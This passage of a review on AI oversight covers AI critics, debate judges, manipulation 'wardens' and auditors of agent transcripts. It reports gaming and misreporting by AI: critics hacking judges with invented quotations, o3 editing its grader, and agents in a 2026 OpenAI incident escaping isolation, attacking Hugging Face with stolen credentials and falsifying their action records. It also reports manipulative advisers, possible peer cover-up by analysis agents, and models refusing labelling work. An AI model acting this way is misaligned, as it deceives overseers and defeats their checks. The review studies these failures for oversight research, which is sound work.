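The critic has the same incentive as the proposer to fool the judge. In early runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour length. Kenton and colleagues then set limits of 50, 100 or 150 words and penalised critiques that exceeded them. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic used bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated. The researchers believe this kind of training will lead to judge hacking unless developers restrict the players.

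A word limit also restricts honest critics. For the database change, 150 words are plenty to name two wrongly merged records, but may be too few to explain a flaw that appears only when three parts of the system interact.

Training also overrode the critic's instructions. Its standard prompt described it as an honest broker and told it to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so by the end, and it behaved the same way when a different prompt told it to make the strongest case against the solution. It learned to point out steps the proposer had skipped, but also to quibble over the wording of problems. An overseer therefore can't assume that a critic will admit to finding nothing wrong just because its instructions tell it to.

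The critic became much less honest when the researchers weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then relied mostly on bluffs, such as invented quotations from the solution or false claims that the proposer had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. Letting the proposer reply raised its accuracy nearly to the level it had reached with the stronger judge and no reply. With the stronger judge, a reply made no difference.

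Kenton and colleagues contrast their main result with concurrent work by Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a proposer and a critic on mathematics problems with a weaker AI judge. The proposer became more accurate there too, but the critic learned to mislead the judge. It condemned every solution in harsh, emotional language. In a longer format, it first agreed that the solution looked right, then declared it wrong in its final turn, when the proposer could no longer answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions. These results came from a single random seed, and the judge's decline was slower and milder when a stronger judge was used.

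Several differences between the experiments could explain the contrast:

| | Kenton and colleagues | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Difficulty of the problems | The proposer had much to learn | The proposer could already solve most of them |
| Length of a critique | At most 50 to 150 words | Up to several hundred words |
| Judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B in the runs with the worst hacking |
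| Judge's accuracy during training | Stable for much longer than without a critic | Fell as the critic learned |

To explain the contrast between the two experiments, Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difficulty of the problems. The model in the other experiment had little left to learn, so the researchers limited how long it could reason to make room for improvement. When most solutions are correct, a critic has few real flaws to find and can win only by inventing some. But Kenton and colleagues' own tests suggest that the word limit and the judge's strength also matter, because removing the limit or weakening the judge produced a critic much like the one in the other experiment. Speaking last can't explain the contrast, because the critic also spoke last in Kenton and colleagues' main format.

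In both experiments, the proposer could improve while the critic misled the judge. Even after harsh critiques, the judge can be slightly more likely to accept correct solutions than incorrect ones, which is enough for the proposer to learn from. Kenton and colleagues saw this again when they told the critic to mislead a weakened judge. The critic invented errors throughout training, yet the proposer's accuracy rose about as much as with an ordinary critic. A critic that helps a proposer improve in training may therefore be a poor adviser for an overseer who has to decide on a single proposal.

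This could be partly because it's hard to learn to persuade a judge of the truth. In a separate test, Kenton and colleagues rewarded the critic according to the known answers, and it soon learned to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. When they instead rewarded it for bringing the judge to the right verdict, it improved only slowly. The judge may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or may have changed its verdict too rarely.

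### Whether the critic needs training

Kenton and colleagues also discuss an experiment by Gould and colleagues (2026), which suggests that training the critic may add little. The researchers generated many solutions and critiques and selected among them using the judge's ratings, without training any model. Choosing the solutions that the judge rated highest lowered accuracy on programming problems, because the judge often preferred wrong ones. Showing the judge a critique of each solution prevented this drop. But using the critiques that most lowered the judge's rating, instead of ordinary ones, made no clear difference to accuracy.

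Preliminary tests by Kenton and colleagues suggest the opposite. A proposer trained against a fixed critic did no better than one with no critic, and they concluded that the proposer and critic must be trained together. The results may differ because training lets the proposer adapt more than selection does. Selection only picks from what a model already writes, while a model in training can learn a new trick and use it on every problem. A fixed critic might therefore withstand selection but fail against training. The selection experiment was also small, with 28 questions in its main analysis, and its estimates became noisier as selection became stricter.

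### When an untrained critic helps

An overseer who consults an existing model needs to know whether a critic helps without special training. Elasky and colleagues tested this with five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. In each pair, the stronger model was both proposer and critic, and the weaker one was the judge. The critic could agree or disagree with the proposer's answer. The researchers compared this with consultancy in which the proposer chose its own answer to defend.

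They scored the judge by *macro-F1*, which prevents a judge from scoring well by giving the same verdict every time. For answers that are in fact correct, the F1 score combines two shares: how many of them the judge accepts, and how many of the answers it accepts are correct. If these shares are *R* and *P*, then

F1 = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*).

The same calculation for incorrect answers gives a second score, and macro-F1 is the average of the two. Suppose 70 of 100 database changes are safe and 30 are flawed. A judge that approves everything is right 70% of the time, but its F1 scores are 0.82 for safe changes and 0 for flawed ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A judge that approves 60 of the safe changes and rejects 20 of the flawed ones is right 80% of the time and has a macro-F1 of 0.76.

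A critic improved this score in three of the five pairs. The last two columns of the table show how often the judge did its own checking in a sample of its correct verdicts.

| Proposer and critic | Judge | Task | Change in macro-F1, in points | Judge checks, without critic | Judge checks, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | +15.7 | 100% | 100% |
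| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | +14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | +14.0 | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Programming | +1.4 | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 | 67% | 53% |

The changes in the last two rows are too small to distinguish from chance. The gain for Qwen3.5-122B fell to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt, so the size of the benefit depends partly on the prompt's wording.

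Elasky and colleagues conclude that a critic helps when two conditions hold. The critic must be better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge must treat the critic's claims as something to check. In the three critic-judge pairs where the critic helped, the judge's score came within three points of the critic's. In the other two pairs, the critic had almost no advantage over the judge. Those judges also checked less when a critic was present and tended to summarise its objections as if they were testimony.

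Every model in the study was better at checking answers than at producing them, so this advantage alone isn't enough to make a critic useful. But both conditions failed in the same two pairs, so the experiment can't show which condition matters more. Because the study had only five pairs, Elasky and colleagues treat their explanation as a well-supported hypothesis.

Most of the benefit came from rejecting wrong answers. In the successful pairs, the critic reduced the share of wrong answers the judge accepted by 7 to 10 percentage points and barely changed the share of correct answers the judge rejected. These critics were not rewarded for winning, and when they were wrong, they had usually endorsed a wrong answer. The trained critics more often made the opposite mistake of attacking correct ones. An overseer should therefore be more suspicious of an untrained critic's approval and of a trained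 critic's objections.

Further exchanges between proposer and critic added no measurable benefit. In the successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94–99% of cases. Kenton and colleagues found that a reply helped a weakened judge, but their critic was making false accusations that the proposer could expose. Elasky and colleagues' critics seldom made false accusations, so the two findings are compatible. Elasky and colleagues also measured only verdicts, so rebuttals might still be useful in training.

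Their summary, *When does debate help a weak judge*, recommends testing both conditions before using a critic on a new kind of task. The overseer of the database change could take 100 old scripts whose outcomes they know, judge each one without the critic, and compare their verdicts with the critic's. They could then judge a fresh set with the critic's help and count how often they looked up the records it named before deciding. The results would apply only to that version of the critic, because training can change how a critic behaves. Kenton and colleagues' critic went from conceding often to conceding rarely within a single training run.

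## Experiments with human overseers

AI judges can stand in for people during training, but an overseer needs to know how people respond to an adviser. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the experiment closest to the overseer's situation. People made decisions while talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. A second AI, the *warden*, read the conversation and could send the person private advice.

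### A second AI that warns about the first

Each of the 120 participants made four decisions:

- which of two candidates to hire
- how much of their computer to open to a coding agent that was building a website
- whether to present a bold or a safe strategy to a company's board
- which of three funds to invest in

For two of the four decisions, chosen at random, the AI was manipulative. Depending on the task, it pushed for the weaker candidate, for access to the person's whole home directory, for the bold strategy although the data suggested it might pay less, or for a fund that earned the broker a high fee. For the other two, it helped honestly. Some participants had a warden throughout and the others had none. The manipulator was Gemini 3 Flash and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash. After each message from the AI, the warden either sent a short note or stayed silent. It couldn't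 block messages or see the AI's private reasoning.

The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% of the time with one. Its success rate fell by 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board strategy. The 19-point fall for hiring was not statistically significant.

The warden also raised false alarms. When the AI was honest, participants with a warden made the right decision 8.6 points less often on average. In the hiring task, the warden tended to mistake ordinary discussion of the candidates' strengths and weaknesses for an attempt to steer the participant. In the investment task, it sometimes treated an honest emphasis on expected returns as manipulation. False alarms about file access did less harm, because people who refused access to a folder usually offered to send the particular files instead.

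Whether a warden is worth having therefore depends on how often the AI it watches is manipulative. The warden prevents 35 bad decisions in every 100 conversations with a manipulative AI and causes 8.6 in every 100 with an honest one. If accepting a bad proposal loses three times as much as turning down a good one, as in the database example, the warden helps on balance only when more than about 8% of the AIs are manipulative. If both mistakes are equally serious, the threshold is about 20%. Half of the conversations in the experiment involved a manipulative AI, which is probably a far higher share than most overseers face.

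The warden never had a reason to mislead anyone. Its instructions described it as a security adviser protecting the person, and told it to look for false urgency, suspicious claims and growing pressure, and to say nothing about routine requests. The experiment therefore shows that people can use honest advice about a dishonest AI, but not whether they would notice a dishonest adviser. Participants rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5 on average, and its honest mistakes changed some of their decisions. A warden trying to discredit a good proposal might have changed more of them.

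Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations across 14 scenarios, with AI models in place of the people. Manipulators succeeded in 34.7% of conversations without a warden and 12.3% with one, but wardens also reduced the success of honest AIs by 14.8 percentage points. To test how capable a warden must be, the researchers used the strongest model in each of seven families as the manipulator and the weakest as its target. A warden no more capable than the target reduced the manipulator's success to 13.5%, and one as capable as the manipulator reduced it to 10.8%. Most of the protection therefore didn't require a warden as capable as the manipulator.

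That is encouraging for an overseer whose trusted adviser is weaker than the proposer, but the simulated targets followed the warden's advice much more closely than people did. Wachowiak and colleagues regard the simulations as a way to compare wardens, not to estimate how easily people can be manipulated. In one comparison, the manipulators' success rate was 23 points lower when the warden explained its concern than when it could send only a fixed warning. The researchers haven't repeated this test with people, so it is unclear whether the human participants responded to the warden's reasons or just to being warned. The manipulator also never saw the warden's notes, and an AI trained against a warden might learn tactics that don't set off a warning.

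### Debate and consultancy with human judges

In most debate experiments, at least one AI argues for a false answer, and people have to work out which AI is doing so. In early studies, people answered reading-comprehension questions about a text that only the debaters could read, and debates of one or two turns did not help them. Michael and colleagues (2023) then found that people judged more accurately after a debate than after consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that more persuasive debaters made judges more accurate, but more persuasive consultants made them less accurate, because judges agreed with a persuasive consultant more often whether or not it was right.

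In those studies, the debaters could supply information that the judge lacked. Carro and colleagues instead studied people who already had an opinion. Across five versions of the experiment, 507 people answered questions about ten scientific and technological developments, such as exascale computing. Each person chose between a true and a false statement and rated their confidence. They then either read a three-round debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 or questioned a single copy assigned to one of the statements, and chose again. The researchers asked participants not to look anything up.

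Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while accuracy in the consultancy group fell slightly, from 51.3% to 48.8%. The different starting points make the comparison less clear, because a group that begins at 41.3% would improve to 50% just by guessing at random the second time. With 92 people in the debate group and 80 in the consultancy group, chance could also explain the gap between their final scores. The answers that people changed are better evidence than these scores.

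| | Debate | Consultancy |
|---|---|---|
| Started with the right answer | 38 | 41 |
| Switched from right to wrong | 4 (11%) | 18 (44%) |
| Started with the wrong answer | 54 | 39 |
| Switched from wrong to right | 19 (35%) | 16 (41%) |

A lone consultant corrected people's mistakes about as often as a debate did, but it talked many more people out of a right answer, so debate helped mainly by protecting correct judgements. Consultancy raised people's average confidence from 57% to 73% without improving their accuracy. Debate raised average confidence less, from 58% to 68%.

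Confidence was a more useful signal after a debate. Of everyone who had read a debate on the statement they were judging, alone or before a group discussion, 61.3% chose correctly. Among those who were at least 85% confident, 75% did. That accuracy would barely justify approving the database change, and these people were still overconfident. Discussing the debate in groups didn't improve accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2% while confidence rose by another five points. An overseer who wants a second human opinion should probably get it before the two reviewers talk.

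In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern with beliefs that people held more strongly. They asked 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus on COVID-19 and 34 who were sceptical of it to judge factual claims about the disease. GPT-4o argued from reference sources, either as one consultant assigned to a random side or as two opposing debaters, and people could ask it questions between rounds. Over 448 sessions in each format, accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% with debate and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% with consultancy.

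Most of the difference came from people who accepted the scientific consensus. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 22.9% of consultancy sessions but only 8.6% of debates. Sceptics improved in both formats, with no statistically significant difference between the two. Accepting the consensus in general gave people no special protection against a bad argument about a particular claim, such as how well homemade masks block aerosols compared with surgical ones.

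In the consultancy sessions, when the consultant argued against a person's first answer, it changed their mind 75% of the time if it was right and 51% of the time if it was wrong. Its arguments therefore carried some information, but people still lost more right answers than they gained, and their accuracy fell from 62.8% to 58.7%. Rahman and colleagues suggest that people often resisted a consultant who disagreed with them, which is hard to reconcile with how many of them changed their answers.

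After consultancy, the confidence ratings had a Brier score (the penalty for inaccurate probabilities described earlier) of 0.335, which is worse than the 0.25 someone would get by claiming to be 50% sure every time. After debates, the score was 0.231, slightly better than 0.25.

Debate lets the honest side reply, but people don't always judge the reply on its substance. In a preregistered experiment by Liu and colleagues, two AIs debated who was guilty in detective stories with known culprits. One accused the culprit and the other accused an innocent suspect, and both had to keep to the facts. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to add jargon, extra length, a logical fallacy or repeated appeals to an early impression. These tactics moved verdicts by 8.6 points. The researchers rewrote the truthful side's speeches as often as the false side's, so the shift measures the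 effect of rhetoric apart from truth. The experiment was too small to show that any single tactic worked on its own.

Liu and colleagues also selected the tactics for effectiveness, keeping a rewritten debate only if it moved at least one of six AI judges towards the rewritten side and moved none the other way. Typical jargon or padding is probably less effective than the tactics they tested. But training that rewards winning arguments could select for effective tactics in the same way.

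Only 30% of judges correctly identified the side that was using a tactic. Those judges chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Judges were right 63% of the time when the truthful side spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. But the speaking order was fixed within each story, and there were only four stories, so some of this gap may be because some stories were easier to solve.

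People who explained their verdict by citing physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for those who gave other reasons, such as motive or opportunity. This is only a correlation, and better detectives may notice physical evidence more. But it is consistent with the case for checkable evidence, and a judge could easily make a habit of asking which facts each side's argument depends on.

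### Growing more confident in wrong answers

The consultants in these experiments were wrong half the time. An overseer's real adviser is likely to be right much more often. This creates a different danger, *over-reliance*, which means following an AI's advice when one would have done better without it. A related problem is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. An overseer who expects the adviser to be right may check its work and notice mainly the evidence that it is right.

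Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, told people that an AI was correct most of the time, but not always. Their main experiment paid 106 freelancers to each answer 48 questions about contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. The participants first estimated which of two answers was right. They then read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, which was right on 75% of the questions, and revised their estimate. They gave a last estimate after researching the question online for about 20 minutes.

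Doing research made people more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong. Looking for evidence with an open mind should, on average, make people less confident in a wrong answer, because a false claim should be harder to support than a true one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that people became surer of the conclusion whenever they found support for any of the claims leading up to it. A wrong answer about surgery, for example, might contain several true statements about anatomy. The effect also appeared in a second wave of participants, who earned an extra $15 for almost every correct answer.

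After this work, participants were right 74% of the time, about as often as if they had copied GPT-4. The half who had also received a list of questions from GPT-4 to guide their research did no better, at 73%. In the first wave, they did slightly worse than the others. Experts thought only about 40% of the suggested questions would have led a non-expert in a useful direction.

A separate group of ten people researched the questions without AI help and also averaged 73%. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers. The group is too small to prove much, but seeing GPT-4's answers may have held back some people who would have done well alone.

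In an earlier experiment in the same paper, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which again was right on three-quarters of them. To reduce deference to the model, half of the participants first read an argument from it for each of the two possible answers. They followed the model less readily and were right more often on the questions it got wrong, with no measurable loss of accuracy on the questions it got right. However, their overall accuracy did not improve significantly. Across both groups, participants were right only 71% of the time, less often than the model alone.

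Recchia and colleagues also re-examined a 2022 experiment by Bowman and colleagues, in which people talking to a language model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On general-knowledge questions, participants who exchanged more than one round of messages with the model were less likely to be right. That may be partly because they talked longer about harder questions, but it also fits a simple strategy in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. A person who follows this strategy can beat the model as long as they know the answers to some questions it gets wrong, even if they never detect an error in its reasoning. The advantage would shrink as models get more of those questions right.

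Both remedies that Recchia and colleagues tried were simple. In the published version, *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026), they caution that their results are little evidence of how well better methods might work. The models were also much weaker than those of late 2026. The finding that transfers most directly is that people can spend 20 minutes checking an answer and end up more confident in a wrong one.

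### Showing evidence or showing a verdict

What an AI adviser shows people could affect how much they rely on it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that people who receive an answer with a persuasive explanation might always defer to the AI, and so add nothing to its judgement. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tested this risk at the same company in *Human-AI Complementarity*.

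The task was to decide whether sentences written by Google's Gemini models were factually accurate. The researchers built an AI fact-checker that split each sentence into claims, searched the web, selected quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. They ran it 50 times on each sentence and measured its confidence by the share of runs that agreed. Over 1,918 sentences, the fact-checker was right 87.7% of the time and individual human raters were right 75.1% of the time.

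People could still help where the AI was unsure. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or less, the AI was right only 60.5% of the time, while a majority vote of human raters was right 71.3% of the time. Giving people those sentences and leaving the rest to the AI raised overall accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%. The method depends on the AI's confidence being a good guide to its errors, and an adviser optimizing for approval would have an incentive to misstate its confidence.

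Jain and colleagues then showed different groups of raters different parts of the fact-checker's output for the difficult sentences. Some saw only search results, some also saw the selected quotations, and others saw combinations that included the reasoning, the verdict or the confidence level. One group saw two opposed analyses, as in a short debate. The raters could also do their own research, and the researchers warned them that the assistant might be wrong.

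Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved raters' overall accuracy, to 73.3%. This evidence helped when the AI fact-checker's verdict was right, raising accuracy from 71.3% without help to 79.3%. It did no measurable harm when the verdict was wrong. Raters were then right 64.0% of the time with the evidence and 61.5% without help, a difference that could be due to chance.

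Raters who also saw the reasoning and the verdict were right 86% of the time when the AI was right, the best result of any group. But they did significantly worse than unaided raters when the AI was wrong, which cancelled most of the gains. Adding a confidence level didn't prevent this. The debate avoided over-reliance but didn't help raters either, and they may simply have ignored it. Rahman and colleagues and Carro and colleagues did find gains from debate, perhaps because their debaters could reply to each other and they compared debate with a single consultant.

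Quotations helped even when the AI drew the wrong conclusion from them, and Jain and colleagues suggest this may be because the evidence was still accurate and useful. The software also guaranteed that each quotation appeared on the web page, so raters could judge it without trusting the AI. For the database change, an adviser could show the overseer the two customer records and hold back its recommendation until the overseer had formed a view.

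Forming a view first may not be enough to keep people from trusting an AI's mistakes. Jain and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which people relied less on an AI's advice if they had to make an initial decision before seeing it. But Recchia and colleagues' participants also gave an estimate before they saw GPT-4's answer, and they still became more confident in its mistakes. Answering first doesn't control what people look for once they know the AI's answer.

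The benefit of evidence also disappeared with practice. In a later round, unaided raters from the same pool had improved from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set of sentences. Evidence no longer helped them on the difficult ones, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made them significantly less accurate than no help. Practice may also explain part of an earlier two-point gain. Combining the AI with raters who had seen its evidence gave an overall accuracy of 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for the AI and unaided raters, but the assisted ratings came later, and some of those raters had already done the task. In the final round, the combination with unaided raters reached 90.3%.

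A critique is partly evidence, because it points to a particular flaw, and partly a verdict, because it asserts that the flaw is real. Saunders and colleagues found in 2022 that AI-written critiques helped people find more flaws. In 2024, OpenAI's CriticGPT, a model trained to find errors in code, outperformed individual human reviewers. Such critics also report flaws that don't exist, and getting them to find more real flaws tends to produce more false ones. Jain and colleagues note that people working with CriticGPT did not do better overall than CriticGPT alone.

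Some false criticisms are easy to expose. When the critics in Kenton and colleagues' study invented quotations, a human reviewer could have caught them by looking for the quotations in the solution. Jain and colleagues' software checked quotations against their web pages in the same way. This check takes little skill, so an overseer could leave it to an ordinary program and spend their time deciding whether the quotation proves anything.

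### Advisers that could mislead and people who could check

The experiments reach different conclusions partly because they gave the AI and the human different advantages.

| Experiment | What the AI had to work with | Whether it could mislead | What people could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachowiak and colleagues | The warden read the whole conversation | The manipulator could; the warden had no reason to | The information they had for the task |
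| Carro and colleagues | General knowledge of science and technology | Yes, when assigned the false statement | Nothing outside the debate or consultancy |
| Rahman and colleagues | Reference sources on each claim | Yes, when assigned the false side | The AI's citations and its answers to their questions |
| Liu and colleagues | The full detective story | By selection and emphasis, but not by inventing facts | Nothing outside the debate |
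| Recchia and colleagues, main experiment | General knowledge | It made mistakes but had no instruction to mislead | Anything they could find online |
| Jain and colleagues | Web searches | It made mistakes but had no instruction to mislead | The quotations and anything they could find online |

In experiments where an AI argued for falsehoods, people mostly had only its words to judge. This favours debate over consultancy, because an opponent is the only check available. When people could do their own research, the AI was giving its honest best answer. Jain and colleagues' result depends on a fact-checker that chose its quotations to find the truth. If it had been trying to get raters to accept a false sentence, it could have selected only the genuine quotations that supported that sentence, like the salesman in Milgrom's model. A program that confirms each quotation is genuine would not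 catch this.

The participants in Wachowiak and colleagues' experiment came closest to facing both conditions. They could check the manipulator's claims against the candidates' profiles or the funds' payoffs, yet without a warden their decisions still matched the manipulator's goal about two-thirds of the time. Some of the warden's notes pointed people back to those facts. In one, the warden told a participant to stick to their own calculation of the expected return. In another, it explained that access to the home directory would expose all their personal files, which a website project didn't need.

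In nearly all of these studies, researchers told the AI what to argue or how to argue it. Training might produce more effective ways of misleading people than instructions do. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, found that models trained on human approval became better at convincing people of wrong answers, even though nobody had told them to deceive anyone. Rewarding a model for getting proposals approved would create the same incentive.

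None of the six experiments in the table gave people both an adviser trained to win their approval and the time and means to check its evidence. A company could run such an experiment on old database changes whose outcomes it knows. Some reviewers would get an adviser rewarded for approvals and others an adviser rewarded for accuracy, without knowing which they had. All could open the customer records. If the reviewers with the approval-seeking adviser passed more flawed changes, the company would learn from the difference how much of the harm checking had failed to prevent. It could then test whether adding a critic rewarded for finding flaws, or requiring reviewers to choose some records themselves, reduced that difference.

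## AI advisers in actual use

Companies and investigators already use AI systems to examine other AI systems' actions, usually without knowing the right answers in advance. An investigation at OpenAI in the summer of 2026 is unusually well documented because the investigators reported their AI advisers' failings as well as their own findings.

### An investigation that depended on AI readers

In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were supposed to work in isolation on a cybersecurity test found a way to exchange messages. Roughly 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, mostly hoping to learn how to fool the test's scoring program. OpenAI let three outsiders examine the records: two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Their report, *Brief independent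 investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes their findings and methods.

The investigators had six days at OpenAI's offices to review about 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Many transcripts ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). *Humans can't fight AI with AI* (Albergotti, 2026) compares the transcripts to 10,000 novels. The investigators used GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, for most of the reading and ran it on about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI.

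This adviser may have had reasons to mislead them. About 5% of the agents in the incident were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, and they had cooperated with the others in activity they knew was out of bounds. In earlier experiments, some models had favoured their own work or protected other AI agents. Wijk and colleagues also worried that reading so many transcripts of agents conspiring might prompt the model to collude.

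For each behaviour of interest, the investigators had GPT-5.6 Sol scan every transcript, list the relevant entries and rate each from 1 to 5. A second agent read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the others, then wrote up its conclusions. The investigators read some transcript passages chosen at random, but an analysis agent had picked most of the passages they read. The agents produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, which was often hard to follow and often didn't highlight the most important findings. People could check only a small part of it and had to take much of the rest on trust.

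### Errors and charitable readings

Some of the errors were ordinary mistakes. One analysis agent left a large amount of data out of a figure, and the investigators didn't notice for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts.

An early search for deception also missed that some of the OpenAI agents had learned to falsify the record of their own actions, so that a transcript showed one command while a different one ran. A later search aimed at tampering found falsified entries in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. The early search may have missed them because it was looking for attempts to deceive people, while the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer. Subtlety does not explain the miss, since the entries were small tests and easy to recognise.

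The analysis agents also tended to adopt the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about. In one case, an attacking agent used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to a private Hugging Face repository and labelled it as routine diagnostics. The analysis agent that wrote up the episode did not clearly say that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators asked a second analysis agent to review the episode, it said the first might have overstated the problem, partly because the attacker had "approval from the board", which was actually the message board the attacking agents were using to coordinate.

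Wijk and colleagues did not see either analysis agent plainly lie, and they had no specific evidence that either had played down the deception on purpose. But they couldn't rule it out, and they doubted they would have noticed. A model that absorbs the viewpoint of whatever it reads could write the same summary as a model that covers for its peers. Replacing the AI intruder with a human one, as researchers did with an employee in the peer-preservation experiments, would help tell them apart. The investigators also suspected that some summaries exaggerated how impressive and well coordinated the attack was, a slant that did not favour the agents' reputation for good behaviour.

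Different prompts reduced these problems somewhat, but Wijk and colleagues still believe a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors. They also say a similar investigation without AI would have been "completely infeasible" in the time they had. Without AI readers, the investigators would have had to leave most of the transcripts unread, so Albergotti goes too far in taking the episode as evidence that people can't count on AI to keep other AI in check.

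### Findings that people could check

Some of the AI's findings required less trust from the investigators than others. To check whether OpenAI had given them nearly all the relevant transcripts, they picked 100 messages at random and asked an analysis agent to find where an agent had written each one. It found the exact step for 93 messages and a likely author for six more. A person can confirm such a match by opening the transcript, much as the overseer of the database change can look up two customer records. Any matches the analysis agent overlooked would have made the collection seem less complete than it was, so such carelessness could not have falsely reassured the investigators.

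They could also check the times the AI had reconstructed for the agents' actions, because OpenAI supplied the true times of 20 actions. Times the AI had read directly from a transcript were right to within seconds, and those it had estimated from neighbouring entries were right to within a few minutes.

Claims about motives were harder to verify. An analysis agent classified the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack at its busiest hour, and reported that 97 were seeking information about the scorer or access to it. Wijk and colleagues published this result but warned that they had not had time to inspect the classifications in detail.

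Overseers had to rely on the adviser most when it claimed that something was absent or rare. According to the analysis agents, the attackers often reasoned about evading automated security checks but seldom about deceiving people. This was the most reassuring finding about the attackers' attitude to humans, but it was also one of the hardest to check. As with flaws in a script, excerpts can prove that plans to deceive people existed but not that they were rare. OpenAI's researchers had the same impression as the agents, although their own monitoring was still under way.

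Another search for agents that had tried to warn a person about the attack found none, though between three and six had considered it. Some reasoned that reporting was not their task, and others saw no easy way to do it. Any of these agents could have been a valuable adviser, since they had seen the misconduct directly. An overseer who wants such warnings should at least give agents a clear way to send them, though the incident does not show how many would have used it.

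### What a 5% false-alarm rate means

The investigators had no answer key, so they couldn't measure how much their AI readers had missed. Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, ran a test on transcripts that people had already labelled. The transcripts came from MALT, a collection that METR (2025) built to test AI monitors. It contains examples of reward hacking and *sandbagging* (deliberate underperformance), along with innocent runs for comparison.

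Hall and Thompson compared AI auditors with each one's alarm threshold set so that it wrongly flagged 5% of the innocent transcripts. The best auditors caught nearly all of the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging. Those tested included GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash. Two other models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 5, refused to label the transcripts. Hall and Thompson suspect that a different prompt would have avoided the refusals, but they kept METR's original wording so that the results would be comparable.

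Some of the labelled cases may be easier than those an overseer would face. In one, OpenAI's o3 model altered the function that graded its work, and wrote in its reasoning that the scorer would now treat every submission as correct. All the auditors recognised this as reward hacking. They would have had less evidence if the model had not written down its plan. Most of the sandbagging was also artificial, because researchers had told the models to underperform and then removed those instructions from the transcripts.

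The effect of a 5% false-alarm rate depends on how common misconduct is. Suppose a company audits 10,000 agent sessions with an auditor that catches 80% of misconduct.

| Sessions with misconduct | Cases caught | Cases missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 (10%) | 800 | 200 | 450 | 64% |
| 100 (1%) | 80 | 20 | 495 | 14% |
| 10 (0.1%) | 8 | 2 | 500 | 1.6% |

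If 1% of sessions involve misconduct, people have to examine 575 alarms to find 80 real cases. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab’s own code* reports that people review roughly thirty summaries a week as part of Anthropic's monitoring of its internal agents. At that pace, reviewing 575 alarms would take about 19 weeks. The company could set the auditor to raise fewer alarms, but the auditor would then miss more real cases.

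Hall and Thompson conclude that the auditors they tested are not suitable where people must catch nearly every case, but are very useful for estimating how common misconduct is. The estimate works because the company can correct for known error rates. If a share *m* of sessions involves misconduct, the auditor flags a share

*f* = 0.80*m* + 0.05(1 − *m*) = 0.05 + 0.75*m*,

so *m* = (*f* − 0.05)/0.75. If the auditor flags 5.75% of sessions, the company can infer that about 1% involved misconduct.

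This correction is sensitive to small errors when misconduct is rare. Suppose the auditor wrongly flags 6% of the company's innocent sessions, rather than the 5% measured in the test. It would then flag about 6.7% of all sessions, and the formula would give a misconduct rate of 2.3%, more than twice the true figure. To avoid this, people could examine a random sample of the alarms and count how many are real.

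A second model can also screen the alarms before people see them. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, a 2026 study of coding-agent transcripts, used Anthropic's Claude Fable to help write the rules for spotting serious cases, then used GPT-5.6 Sol as a sceptical verifier of those cases. If a verifier dismissed 90% of the false alarms in the 1% example and kept 90% of the real cases, people would have about 120 alarms to read, 59% of them real. But a verifier can also discard real alarms. In the Hugging Face investigation, the second analysis agent argued that a real case of deception was less serious than the first agent had suggested.

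### How developers review agents' work

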